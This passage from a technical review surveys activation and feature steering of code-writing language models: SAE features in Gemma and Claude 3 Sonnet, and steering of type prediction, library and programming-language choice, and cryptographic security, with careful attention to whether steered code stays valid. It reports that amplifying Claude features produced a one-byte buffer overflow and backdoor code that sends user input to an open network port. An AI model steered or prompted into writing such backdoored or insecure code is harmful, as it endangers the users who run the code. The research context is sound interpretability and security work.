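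Experiments on prose suggest a likely reason. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores based on the 20 tokens its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much more likely one of the 20 became. In Google's Gemma 2 models, few features scored high on both.

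A feature that detected the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It had no effect at low strength, but at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair, with an output score of 0.81, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair at moderate strength and repeat "hair" at high strength.

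Amplifying a feature that detects a concept seems to make the model continue as if the concept were already there. In a smiley, the file often ends after the mouth, so amplifying a mouth detector might finish the drawing early instead of changing the mouth's shape, though this is inferred from results on prose.

Word promotion can't fully explain the drawings either, because the word "smile" does not occur in a path. Steering negatively on "say smile" directly lowers the logit of a word the model was not going to write, so the frown must come from what later layers do with the altered residual stream. Positive steering carries an extra risk in strict notations, because a promoted word such as "cat" is an error in a list of coordinates. The strength may therefore need to be chosen most carefully for the features that steer best.

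The gain from selecting features depends on the baseline. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, the average AxBench score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The nearly threefold gain they report is relative to AxBench's own SAE results, which were lower than theirs even before filtering. Prompting scored higher, at about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking features only by how closely their activation tracks a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

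The finding about layers applies less clearly to Anthropic's drawing features, which came from a middle layer. In Gemma 2, detecting features were concentrated in early layers and promoting features in late ones, and middle layers scored low on both.

### Code features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had published similar demonstrations with code in 2024. They found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on the misspelled variable `rihgt` in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in directions written in English. It was also active on division by zero and invalid arguments, so they labelled it "code error". Like the eye feature, it was not limited to one notation, and later studies found steering directions shared across programming languages.

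Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on the name `bar` when `bar` performed addition, but not when `bar` multiplied. It was also active when `bar` only called another function that added.

The researchers clamped these features, and one for unsafe code, to multiples of their highest observed activation:

| Feature and strength | Prompt | What the model wrote |
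|---|---|---|
| Code error, 3× | A correct adding function, called with 1 and 2 | A Python error report |
| Code error, −5× | The same function with the `rihgt` bug | The answer 3, as if there were no bug |
| Code error, −5× | The buggy function, followed by an extra `>>>` | The function again, without the bug |
| Addition, 5× | A question about a function that multiplies 1 by 2 | The answer 3, and an explanation that the function returns a sum |
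| Unsafe code, 5× | A C program that copies a string | A memory buffer one byte too small |

The error report followed Python's layout, but its message, that Python could not add two integers, was false. It also named a script file, although the prompt showed code typed into an interactive session, and no grammar check would catch that mismatch.

The C program is the closest parallel to the smile. Steering changed the memory the model reserved from `strlen(str1) + 1` bytes to `strlen(str1)` bytes. A string in C ends with a zero byte that `strlen` does not count, so the steered program reserved 13 bytes for "Hello, World!", which needs 14. The program is still syntactically valid, but it has a security hole.

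Another feature, for backdoors, made the model write code that opened a network port and sent user input to it, with variable names such as `socket_backdoor`. Variable names and comments can contain almost any word, so a feature that makes certain words more likely can change them without breaking the syntax.

Only some of these results come from tests of generated code. Steering the addition feature, for instance, changed how the model interpreted a program in the prompt, and the output was a prose explanation. Templeton and colleagues also warn that the rewritten function depended on details of the prompt.

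### From examples to rates

One steered drawing that renders shows that steering can change content while keeping the syntax valid, but not how often this happens. Tarng and colleagues do not report how many drawings they generated or how many failed to parse. In the introduction to their post, readers are asked to treat such work as "preliminary experiments" described at a lab meeting.

The researchers' post and Willison's description together cover eight steered SVG faces: the frown, the straight mouth, the cat, the wrinkles, the unicorn, the owl, the lion and the eye. Even if these were a random sample and all eight files were valid, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. If the researchers picked the best drawings, the rate could be higher still.

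A proper estimate needs a count from unsteered models for comparison. Nedungadi and colleagues provide one for a small drawing language based on Python. Unsteered models made 13,200 attempts, of which 98.0% ran and rendered. Of those valid drawings, 7.4% were almost entirely one colour, so some drawings that rendered were effectively empty.

Studies of steered prose that count failures have found many, which a gallery of successes would leave out. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered Gemma 2 2B with 100 features related to refusal. At one layer, 88 of them raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points at some strength. But about 24% of the outputs at that layer were degenerate, meaning very short, repetitive or highly improbable, and the researchers excluded these when they measured refusals. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the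 Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's 2024 approach on Llama 3.1 and found that basic steering worked but was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

Testing a feature at only one strength can also give a misleading picture of what it does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. At a middle strength, the small model Qwen3-1.7B replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those outputs were fully coherent. When they suppressed three features at once, some recipes and instructions for changing a tyre kept their sentence structure but had placeholders in place of content, and a program altered in the same way could still parse.

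## Steering the choice of type, language and library

Researchers have measured how often steering works on three single choices in a program: a variable's type, the library, and the programming language. These choices constrain the rest of the program to different degrees. A wrong type annotation leaves the following lines readable, the library determines which functions later code can call, and the language determines nearly every syntax token.

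### Restoring a mispredicted type

Python and TypeScript let programmers declare the type of a variable or leave it out. In `def is_palindrome(s: str)`, the annotation `str` declares that `s` is a piece of text. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tested whether models can fill in a missing annotation from the surrounding code. They collected real programs for which a model gave the right type, then made random edits, one after another, until it gave a wrong one. Each edit did one of four things:

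- renamed a function's argument
- deleted another annotation
- renamed a type that the program defines, such as a class
- gave a built-in type a new name

None of these edits changes what the program does. In one 70-line Python program, renaming the argument `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict the made-up type `Repository` instead of `dict`.

Lucchetti and Guha built the steering vector using difference in means with matched examples. They recorded the activation at the last token before the missing type, subtracted the edited program's activation from the original's, and averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. The vector worked best when they added it at five consecutive layers, somewhat past the middle of the model.

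The experiments covered StarCoderBase 1B and 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. Each test set held 100 programs that the model had got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. In TypeScript, steering restored the right type in 50–60% of the programs made with all four edits, and in up to 80% of those where the edits only renamed types.

An earlier version of the study under the same title, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives exact figures for the smaller StarCoderBase model on larger test sets. The table shows the percentage of wrong types that each vector corrected:

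| Edits | Python programs: Python / TypeScript / random vector | TypeScript programs: TypeScript / Python / random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 / 85 / 10 | 75 / 77 / 11 |
| Remove annotations | 48 / 38 / 20 | 41 / 36 / 31 |
| Rename variables | 24 / 24 / 17 | 29 / 20 / 26 |
| All edits | 36 / 27 / 16 | 51 / 34 / 11 |

Even a random vector corrects some predictions. The code is edited only until the model makes a mistake, so the right type is probably often a close second, and almost any disturbance can make it the top prediction again. The effect of steering is therefore the gap between the computed vector and the random one. That gap is very large for renamed types. For renamed variables in TypeScript it is only 3 points, although it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the computed vector corrected 26% of predictions and the random one 9%.

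The vectors also transferred between the two languages, which differ in syntax but have similar type systems. For renamed types, a vector from the other language did about as well as one from the same language. In the five-model study, TypeScript and Python vectors reached comparable accuracy on Python programs. Results varied more in the small model. With all edits, the Python vector corrected 34% of TypeScript programs, compared with 51% for the TypeScript vector, and for renamed variables it did worse than the random vector. The better results are similar to the finding that the eye feature was active in SVG, ASCII art and prose. Work on secure code has also found directions shared by four programming languages.

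The vector is an average over programs with many different right answers, so, as with closing brackets, it cannot contain the answer to any one of them. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models already have a working mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits stop it from activating while the vector reactivates it. Steering almost always helped more than putting two worked examples in the prompt. In a test on Python programs with renamed types, fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter model matched steering within one pass over the training data.

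Type-checking results help to explain the remaining failures. A type checker tests whether a program's declared types are consistent, but some wrong answers pass because they are only vague, such as `any`, which accepts every value. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer predictions where more of the wrong answers had passed the checker (a correlation of −0.69). So steering helped most when the original mistake made the program inconsistent, and it did little to make a vague type precise.

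#### Why the syntax survives

Keeping the code syntactically valid is unusually easy in this experiment, because the prompt already contains the code before and after the gap and the vector acts only at the last token before the answer. The grammar accepts any type name after `s:`, even the made-up `Repository`, so replacing `int` with `str` changes the type without breaking the syntax.

Errors also have little opportunity to add up, because the vector acts at one position instead of hundreds. Exact-match scoring ensures that every answer counted as correct is a legal type. For the uncorrected answers, the accuracy figures do not separate wrong types from text that isn't a type.

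The test sets also contain only programs that the model got wrong without steering, so they show how often the vector corrects a wrong prediction but not how often it would change a correct one to a wrong one.

### Steering toward a library

Choosing a library affects more of the program. Rahman and colleagues steered three models, CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B, between the two sides of five pairs:

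| Pair | Purpose | What has to change in the code |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy and CuPy | Arrays of numbers, on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip | Often little more than the import, since CuPy imitates NumPy |
| Matplotlib and Seaborn | Charts | The import and the plotting calls |
| STL and Boost | General-purpose C++ components | Header files and names |
| PyTorch and TensorFlow | Neural networks | The import and most calls |
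| Python and C++ | Programming languages | Almost all of the syntax |

For each library pair, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts asking for one library, 100 asking for the other and 100 neutral ones. The prompts for Python and C++ came from MultiPL-E, an existing set of programming problems, and the researchers made neutral versions by removing the function signatures. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half for testing, and added the vector at every token.

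Without steering, neutral prompts mostly produced Python and NumPy, and rarely C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering moved all three models toward the chosen option. In CodeGemma, it often determined the outcome almost completely. Qwen also responded strongly, but was easier to steer toward common targets than rare ones. The effect on Llama was weaker and less uniform.

Steering also worked in many cases where the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite option. It was most effective toward PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and weaker toward Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Switching from NumPy to CuPy requires very few changes, so CuPy should have been one of the easiest targets if the amount of new syntax were the main obstacle. The model's familiarity with the library seems to matter more, perhaps because a rare library starts with a much lower logit than its common alternative.

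Rahman and colleagues tested steering strength by raising α from 1 to 4.5 for CodeGemma on the charting pair. The share of outputs on the target side kept growing, and with it the success score, but beyond a moderate strength the code became increasingly repetitive or incomplete.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, checked only whether an output matched the target, and the researchers ran neither a parser nor unit tests. A program that imports Seaborn could therefore count as a success even if it was unfinished or called functions that Seaborn does not have. The results are good evidence that a vector can change which library a model uses, but they do not show how many of the steered programs would run.

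### Changing the whole grammar

Steering from Python to C++ differs from the other cases because the vector has to change the output's syntax as well as its content. The Python and C++ examples used to build the vector follow different rules, so it should favour `{` over `:` at the start of a block.

Which token that preference affects first makes a large difference. At the start of the output, Python and C++ are both open, and a small shift can decide between them. If the model then writes `#include <iostream>`, everything it writes afterwards can attend to that line, which makes C++ syntax more likely. The vector and the context now favour the same tokens. But if the model has already begun with `def solve(n):`, the context favours Python while the vector keeps favouring C++. A vector too weak to change the first line could still win at some later position where Python's lead is small,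 and produce something like this illustration:

`def solve(n):`
`    total = 0;`
`    while (n > 0) {`

The semicolon in the second line is legal but unusual in Python. The brace in the third line makes the program invalid in both languages. Rahman and colleagues avoided the most obvious source of such conflicts by removing the function signatures from their neutral prompts. But in an editor, a model often has to continue existing code.

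### Scientific code in C++

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, wanted models to write scientific code in C++, which is common in that field but seldom chosen by the models. They sampled 25 answers to each of 84 problems, such as solving a system of equations.

Their first method raised the activation of a single neuron in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by a fixed amount. They chose the neuron whose weights most favoured the token "CPP". When the prompt allowed only Python or C++, the steered model chose C++ in 80–100% of samples on almost every problem. It had already chosen C++ about 73% of the time without steering, which left limited room for an increase. The preference without steering is less clear when the prompt also allows Java and Julia, because the study reports mostly Python in one place and 76% Java in another.

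Sharma and Raman identified the language from the first two tokens of the output, which form the label that opens a code block. They therefore measured a single choice at one position, as when a model fills in a missing type. A block labelled as C++ would count as C++ regardless of what code followed the label.

The single neuron proved fragile, since the best neuron and strength varied with the model and the prompt. The second method, gradient-refined adaptive activation steering or G-ACT, chooses among several vectors:

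1. For each training problem, run the model with a request for C++ and with a request for Python, and subtract the activations.
2. Sort these differences into a few clusters and take the average of each as a steering vector. The 3-billion-parameter model had four clusters.
3. Train a linear probe at each layer to predict which cluster a new activation belongs to.
4. During generation, add the vector of the predicted cluster.

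"Gradient-refined" probes are trained further while the model is being steered. This raised their average accuracy from 40.5% to 55.6% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.3% to 19.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy here is how often a probe picked the right cluster, not how often the model wrote C++.

The largest reported gain, from 0% to 61.5% in the first seven layers of the smaller model, may also mean less than it seems. The study reports a macro-F1, which weights every cluster equally, of only 0.254 for these layers. A probe that always picked the same cluster would get these two scores if that cluster held 61.5% of the test problems and two others held the rest. In that case, G-ACT would add the same vector for every problem at those layers, as ordinary steering does.

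Sharma and Raman report that G-ACT produced only C++ in repeated trials on two prompts. Generation took about 40% longer on the smaller model and 17% longer on the larger one.

#### Does the code compile?

The study gives no compilation rate, and Sharma and Raman place a full check of correctness outside its scope. They do print four steered C++ programs, and each contains at least one error that a C++ compiler would reject:

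| Method and model | Task | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron, 3B | System of equations | Uses `sum` outside the loop that declares it |
| Single neuron, 3B | Angular momentum of phonons | `double N_Bohr_Q *= 0;` declares a variable and multiplies it in one step |
| G-ACT, 3B | System of equations | Passes a pointer to a function that expects a vector |
| G-ACT, 70B | Air flow over a wedge | `t % 1.0` takes a remainder of decimal numbers |

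Only the phonon program has a syntax error. The other three parse but fail a later check. Two of the errors would be legal in Python, where a variable created in a loop still exists after the loop and `%` works on floating-point numbers. They look like Python usage written in C++ syntax, and a judge looking for braces and semicolons would miss them.

Steering may not have caused these errors. The unsteered Python program for the phonon task also contains a syntax error, and the study includes no unsteered C++ for comparison. Small models also make many mistakes in scientific code. But the steered phonon program does not parse, even though the paper presents it as an example of changing the language while keeping the code functionally correct.

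### Complete switches and mixtures

Neither study of steered language could have counted outputs that mix languages, because Rahman and colleagues' judge gave a yes-or-no answer and Sharma and Raman relied on the opening label. The closest large-scale evidence concerns models that change language without steering. In *Programming Language Confusion*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025) gave ten models programming problems in 13 languages. They used a set of detectors to identify the language of each answer, then parsed the answer in that language.

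Between 74% and 98% of the answers were in the requested language, depending on the model. Of those in the wrong language, 93–99% still parsed. A mixture of languages would normally fail to parse in any single language, so mixtures can account for at most about 7% of the wrong-language answers in this test. So models that used the wrong language usually switched completely, which fits the idea that the first few lines commit the model to one grammar. They most often switched to Python or to a language similar to the one requested, such as Java instead of C#.

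Programs could parse without working equally well. Depending on the problem set, 39–76% of StarCoder2-15B's programs in the right language passed at least one unit test, compared with 21–63% of those in the wrong language.

Syntax errors were much more common when Moumoula and colleagues asked four quantised models, whose weights are rounded to save memory, to translate programs between languages. Wrong-language answers were rare, but only 35–63% of them parsed, compared with 80–86% of the answers in the right language. In translation, the source program stays in the prompt and keeps exposing the model to the old syntax. This resembles steering a model away from Python when the prompt is full of it, although Moumoula and colleagues do not report how many of the failures mixed languages.

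#### Unit tests in the target language

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that steering can produce a complete switch. A steered program counted as a success only if it passed six unit tests in the target language. A program that mixed two incompatible grammars would not run, so this test rules out most mixtures.

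The researchers edited the keys and values at the last few dozen tokens of the prompt, instead of adding a vector to the residual stream at every token. Keys and values are the stored vectors through which attention heads read earlier tokens. The last few dozen tokens were the same in every prompt and named neither the task nor the language. The researchers then blocked attention to the part of the prompt that named them, so the model had to work from the edited tokens.

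The hardest two-part test began with a prompt that specified neither a language nor a function. One edit, estimated only from prompts in other languages, supplied the function, and a second, estimated from other functions, supplied the language. Together they could make a model write, for example, a digit-summing function in Haskell. Success remained high in the capable models but fell substantially when a third edit was added to select a loop or recursion. The four functions were simple calculations on the digits of a number, and the researchers had picked models that could already work without access to the description.

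In a related test, the researchers copied the whole stored state instead of adding a difference. They gave a model a program in one language, then copied the model's state into a prompt that asked for another language and contained no example. This transferred the computation but not the original language's syntax. Across four models, 93–100% of the resulting programs passed, counting only cases where the model could already reproduce the function without access to the example.

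A likely reason is that models process a program's function and its language at different depths. Christensen and colleagues compared activations for 20 programs in each of ten languages. In the middle layers, function accounted for more of the variation than language did, while language mattered more in the layers before and after.

However, the separation is incomplete. A vector for "use a loop", taken from Haskell prompts, made Gemma 4 write Java with a recursive helper function that carried a running total. When asked in words to use a loop, the model wrote an ordinary `while` loop. The steered program was Haskell-like in style but still legal Java.

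How well the method works also depends on the model. In Mistral-Small-3.2, the edits largely failed. They were too weak to override the original request while the model still had access to it. Blocking that access made the edits succeed more often, but the model then produced far less working code. This drop is not evidence that the language edit itself broke the syntax, because blocking the description also removes information that this model normally refers back to as it writes.

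## Steering toward secure code with validity counted separately

Fixing a security hole often takes only a small change to a program. For example, replacing a weak hash function with a strong one may change a single name. This makes security a good test of whether steering can change what a program does without breaking its syntax. The vector has to change one particular choice, and automated tools can check separately whether that choice changed and whether the rest of the program is still valid.

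*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that models' activations distinguish vulnerable code from secure code more accurately than standard prompting does, and used this information for steering. But a security score alone can be misleading. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) put a comment about security before the code a model had to complete. StarCoder2-7B's security rate rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but the share of its programs that passed their unit tests fell from 73.0% to 19.6%. Models given such a comment often wrote only more comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

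*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring security and structural validity on the same outputs. Its method, CrypSteer, steers models away from ten common mistakes in using cryptography.

### Programs that differ in one choice

CrypSteer starts from pairs of programs that do the same task and differ in one security decision. These are five of the ten:

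| Decision | Insecure version | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
| Length of an RSA key | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Rounds of computation when deriving a key from a password | 100 | 100,000 |
| Encryption key | Fixed text in the code | Random bytes |
| Encryption mode | ECB | CBC |

Five GPT models wrote 12,000 original programs, 300 for each combination of misuse and language (Java, TypeScript, C# and Python). Another GPT model turned each original into a secure and an insecure version in each of four layouts, giving 48,000 pairs. The layouts differ in whether the value is in a variable or directly in the call, and in whether a helper function supplies it.

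All 96,000 programs passed the researchers' validity checks, so the secure and insecure programs do not differ in validity. By the earlier argument about logit leads, a vector built from such pairs should do little to raise the logits of some form tokens relative to others.

For each original, Lu and colleagues computed a repair vector:

d = ¼ Σ [h̄(secure) − h̄(insecure)]

The sum runs over the four layouts, and h̄ is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the program's body. The chosen layer is the one at which linear probes best separated secure from insecure programs in languages and misuse categories absent from the probes' training data.

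### One direction from many repairs

One vector can work for many repairs only if those repairs change the activations in similar ways. Lu and colleagues compared the directions of these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine was 0.607 for the same repair in different languages and 0.130 for different repairs within one language. The other four models gave similar figures. So the model represents switching to SHA-256 similarly in Java and Python, but quite differently from lengthening a key. This is more evidence that programming languages share some directions, like the type vectors that transferred between Python and TypeScript.

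The average of 0.130 between different repairs still leaves a little in common, and CrypSteer extracts it in three steps:

1. Divide each of the 12,000 repair vectors by its own length.
2. Find the ten axes, all at right angles to one another, that account for the most variation among the results, using singular value decomposition.
3. Each axis can be followed in two opposite directions, which gives twenty candidates. Keep the single candidate that agrees on average with the repairs in the most misuse categories.

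The division matters because a plain average would mostly reflect a few kinds of repair. In Llama, the average repair length for the longest combination of language and misuse was 19 times that for the shortest.

Lu and colleagues tested the direction on new programs by rebuilding it from 70% of the originals and comparing it with the repairs in the other 30%. In Llama, 95% of those repairs had a positive cosine with the direction. The average cosine was 0.343, so only about a third of a typical repair's length lies along the direction.

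Steering adds this direction at the last prompt token and at every generated token:

h' = h + ασv

Here v has length 1, and σ is the typical distance of a program's average activation from the mean of all 96,000 programs. σ was 1.45 in Llama and 17.58 in Qwen2.5-Coder, so setting the strength in units of σ scales the added vector to each model's activations.

### Security and validity on the same outputs

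Lu and colleagues wrote 200 new prompts and sampled 30 programs for each, which gives 6,000 outputs per model and setting. A program counts as secure if all its relevant cryptographic calls follow the rule for that misuse. To count as structurally valid, it has to pass six checks:

- it parses or compiles
- its imports exist
- it uses a supported library for the task
- it calls the operations that the task needs
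- it passes compatible arguments
- it connects the operations into a complete sequence

Checking a call's arguments is much stricter than parsing the code. In Python's `cryptography` library, for example, `modes.ECB()` takes no argument, while `modes.CBC(iv)` needs an initialization vector. If a model steered from ECB to CBC writes `modes.CBC()`, it has switched modes as intended and its code parses, but the call fails the argument check.

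The table gives each rate without steering and at +1σ, in percent. The last column is the rate for both divided by the rate for valid outputs.

| Model | Secure | Valid | Both | Secure share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.08 → 77.08 | 72.67 → 69.50 | 47.52 → 57.18 | 65 → 82 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.27 → 56.68 | 37.92 → 39.30 | 21.33 → 26.53 | 56 → 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.17 → 66.97 | 74.68 → 72.00 | 44.83 → 50.53 | 60 → 70 |
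| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.23 → 69.52 | 73.82 → 72.15 | 50.58 → 52.90 | 69 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.87 → 68.72 | 89.12 → 86.92 | 55.83 → 60.87 | 63 → 70 |

With steering, all five models wrote more programs that were both secure and valid, and the increase was statistically significant in every model except Qwen-Coder. Validity fell by 2 to 3 points in four of the models, but only Llama's drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. CodeGemma is a weak test of whether steering makes code invalid, because more than 60% of its programs were already invalid without steering.

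The security score still overstates the benefit, because a program can make the secure choice and fail the validity check. Llama's outputs divide as follows (in percent):

| Llama's outputs | −1σ | No steering | +1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and valid | 18.2 | 47.5 | 57.2 |
| Valid only | 35.6 | 25.2 | 12.3 |
| Secure only | 15.0 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| Neither | 31.2 | 12.8 | 10.6 |

Llama gained 15 points in security at +1σ, but about 5 of those points came from programs that failed the validity check. In Qwen-Coder, such programs accounted for more than half of the gain.

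Lu and colleagues do not report which of the six checks the invalid programs failed. The 3 points that Llama lost could be unclosed brackets, missing arguments or a mixture, so the net increase in syntax errors was at most 3 points unless steering also repaired other faults. The researchers did not run unit tests either, because the programs had no common way to start them or pass them data. They reviewed 500 outputs with the help of AI and found only 76 suitable for such tests. The automatic labels seem reliable. One author checked 600 outputs without knowing their labels and disagreed with 9 on validity and 16 on security.

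#### The opposite direction

Subtracting the vector made the code less secure in every model, as expected, but the effect on validity varied widely. In Qwen-Coder, security fell from 64.23% to 50.43% while validity rose slightly, from 73.82% to 74.82%, which is close to the ideal of changing content without affecting form. In Llama, security fell from 62.08% to 33.22%, but validity also fell, from 72.67% to 53.78%.

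Llama's validity thus fell by 19 points in one direction and 3 in the other, although the vectors had exactly the same length. This agrees with the formula for a token's lead, which depends on the direction of v as well as its size. Lu and colleagues built three other security vectors of that length by simpler averaging, and subtracting them lowered Llama's validity by between 6 and 14 points.

Some of Llama's drop in security may come from damaged programs. The evaluator labels a program "unknown" if it contains no recognisable use of the relevant function, and "unknown" programs do not count as secure. But the vector also changed the content of the programs, since only 34% of those that remained valid were secure, compared with 65% before steering.

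#### Strength, language and type of repair

Raising the strength from 1σ to 2σ lowered validity further, and in four of the five models it also lowered the share of programs that were both secure and valid. The useful range therefore ends below 2σ for most of these models, which leaves little room for error for anyone who chooses a strength without measuring validity.

At +1σ, validity fell most in TypeScript, by between 5 and 8 points in every model except CodeGemma. In Qwen2.5-7B, TypeScript programs became more secure (56.9% to 62.5%), but validity fell from 65.7% to 57.5%, and fewer programs were both secure and valid than before. Python validity fell by less than 2 points in two models and rose in the other three. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two languages.

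The results also depend on the type of repair. When Llama had to choose the number of rounds for deriving a key, steering raised security from 65% to 85% and left validity at about 70%. As with the smile that became a frown, steering had to change only one number. When Llama had to replace a fixed key with a random one, security rose from 55% to 67%, validity fell from 66% to 58%, and the share of programs that were both secure and valid stayed at 43%. A random key needs a new function call and often an import, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. But the pattern did not hold for DeepSeek, which lost 6 points of validity when it had to choose the number of rounds.

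Steering can also make results worse when the model already chooses secure code most of the time. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B chose a secure algorithm for message authentication codes in 93.5% of programs. With steering, that share fell to 91.2%, validity fell from 84.7% to 72.8%, and the combined rate fell by 11 points.

### Vectors for unseen languages and misuses

A vector that had merely memorised particular repairs, such as the name SHA-256, should fail on others. Lu and colleagues therefore rebuilt the direction without the language they were about to test, then without the misuse category, then without either. The table shows the gain over no steering at +1σ, first in security and then in programs that were both secure and valid, in percentage points:

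| Model | All data | Language left out | Misuse left out | Both left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 15.0 / 9.7 | 15.0 / 9.8 | 13.2 / 8.6 | 13.4 / 9.1 |
| CodeGemma | 10.4 / 5.2 | 9.5 / 5.1 | 8.3 / 4.4 | 8.0 / 4.5 |
| Qwen | 10.8 / 5.7 | 11.4 / 6.0 | 10.2 / 5.7 | 9.9 / 5.6 |
| Qwen-Coder | 5.3 / 2.3 | 5.0 / 1.8 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 4.5 / 1.6 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 / 5.0 | 5.1 / 2.8 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 6.7 / 4.6 |

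Most of the gain remained. The figures are averages over all 40 combinations of language and misuse, so they do not show whether every combination improved. The test slightly favors the method, because the researchers kept the layer and the value of σ they had chosen using all the data.

The shared direction did at least as well as one made for each combination of language and misuse. With the shared direction, 57.2% of Llama's programs were secure and valid, compared with 52.3% with the specific ones. The difference also favoured the shared direction in the other models but was too small to be reliable. Averaging over many kinds of repair may cancel details specific to one task, some of which could interfere with the rest of the program. The search for the best axis added little. Simply averaging the repair vectors, each divided by its length, gave combined rates within about 1 point of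 CrypSteer's in all five models.

### Safety and correctness at different attention heads

CrypSteer's checks do not show that a program does its task. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, also measured functional correctness. They sampled Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labelled them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known vulnerability patterns. This gave 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs in five classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The programs in each pair were written for the same task but can differ in many ways besides security, so these pairs are less controlled than CrypSteer's.

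Yan and Yao added vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads rather than steering the whole residual stream. They compared two ways of choosing among Llama's 1,024 heads.

#### Probe accuracy and causal effect

Probe accuracy shows how well a head's output distinguishes safe code from vulnerable code. To measure causal effect, Yan and Yao set one head's output to zero and gave the model a safe and a vulnerable program for the same task. They then compared how probable the model found each:

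margin = log-probability per token of the safe program − log-probability per token of the vulnerable program

If turning a head off shrinks the margin, that head was promoting safe code. This test is slow, so it covers only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes.

Within that group, probe accuracy and causal effect were unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The head with the largest effect ranked between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy, depending on the vulnerability. This experiment confirms the earlier warning that a probe can find information the model does not use. But the result covers only the top quarter of heads. The correlation across all 1,024 could be higher, and heads with larger effects may lie outside the group.

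Yan and Yao reduced vulnerabilities more by steering causally ranked heads than by steering heads ranked by probe. For cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a visitor has submitted, the vulnerability rate fell from 54.9% to 17.6% with the causally ranked heads and to 52.9% with the probe-ranked heads. But steering the causally ranked heads also lowered correctness in four of the five classes, by 4 to 19 points. On their combined score for safety and correctness, the probe-ranked heads did better in three classes.

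#### Adding a correctness direction

Yan and Yao's remedy, DuoSteer, adds a second vector. They built it from about 400 pairs per class in which both programs were safe but only one was correct, so the difference should contain correctness and not safety. They added it at the heads with the largest causal effect on correctness, with its own strength. (Researchers have also derived correctness directions from test results alone.)

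The table shows the results without steering, with the safety vector alone and with both vectors, in percent:

| Vulnerability | Vulnerable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (opening files outside the permitted folder) | 32.9 / 27.1 / 30.0 | 72.9 / 54.3 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 17.6 / 3.9 | 90.2 / 78.4 / 82.3 |
| Code injection (running user input as code) | 51.0 / 33.3 / 37.2 | 25.5 / 9.8 / 27.5 |
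| Skipped certificate checks | 5.9 / 7.8 / 7.8 | 41.2 / 60.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) | 64.7 / 19.6 / 0.0 | 58.8 / 54.9 / 94.1 |

The best result was for unsafe deserialisation, where no program was vulnerable and 94.1% were correct. The worst was for path traversal, where steering barely reduced the vulnerability and lowered correctness by 11.5 points. This may be because most of the safe deserialisation programs replace one dangerous function with a safer one, while the path traversal pairs have no dominant type of repair. With only five classes to compare, this explanation is a guess.

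The safety and correctness vectors were nearly at right angles. Their average cosine across all heads was between −0.16 and 0.08 in each class, so moving along one direction changes the activations little along the other. Yan and Yao also tried a single vector that contrasted safe, correct programs with vulnerable, incorrect ones, but it scored worse than DuoSteer in every class. At strengths above 3, the output in all five classes collapsed into empty strings, repeated tokens or text that was not proper code. The vectors for form and content may therefore need separate strengths.

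*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) also found that two vectors worked better than one, although its method edits a model's weights rather than its activations. The method combines a vector from secure code with one from insecure code. Leaving out one or the other reduced the share of programs that were both secure and correct by an average of 8.0 or 11.1 points.

#### How far to trust the gains

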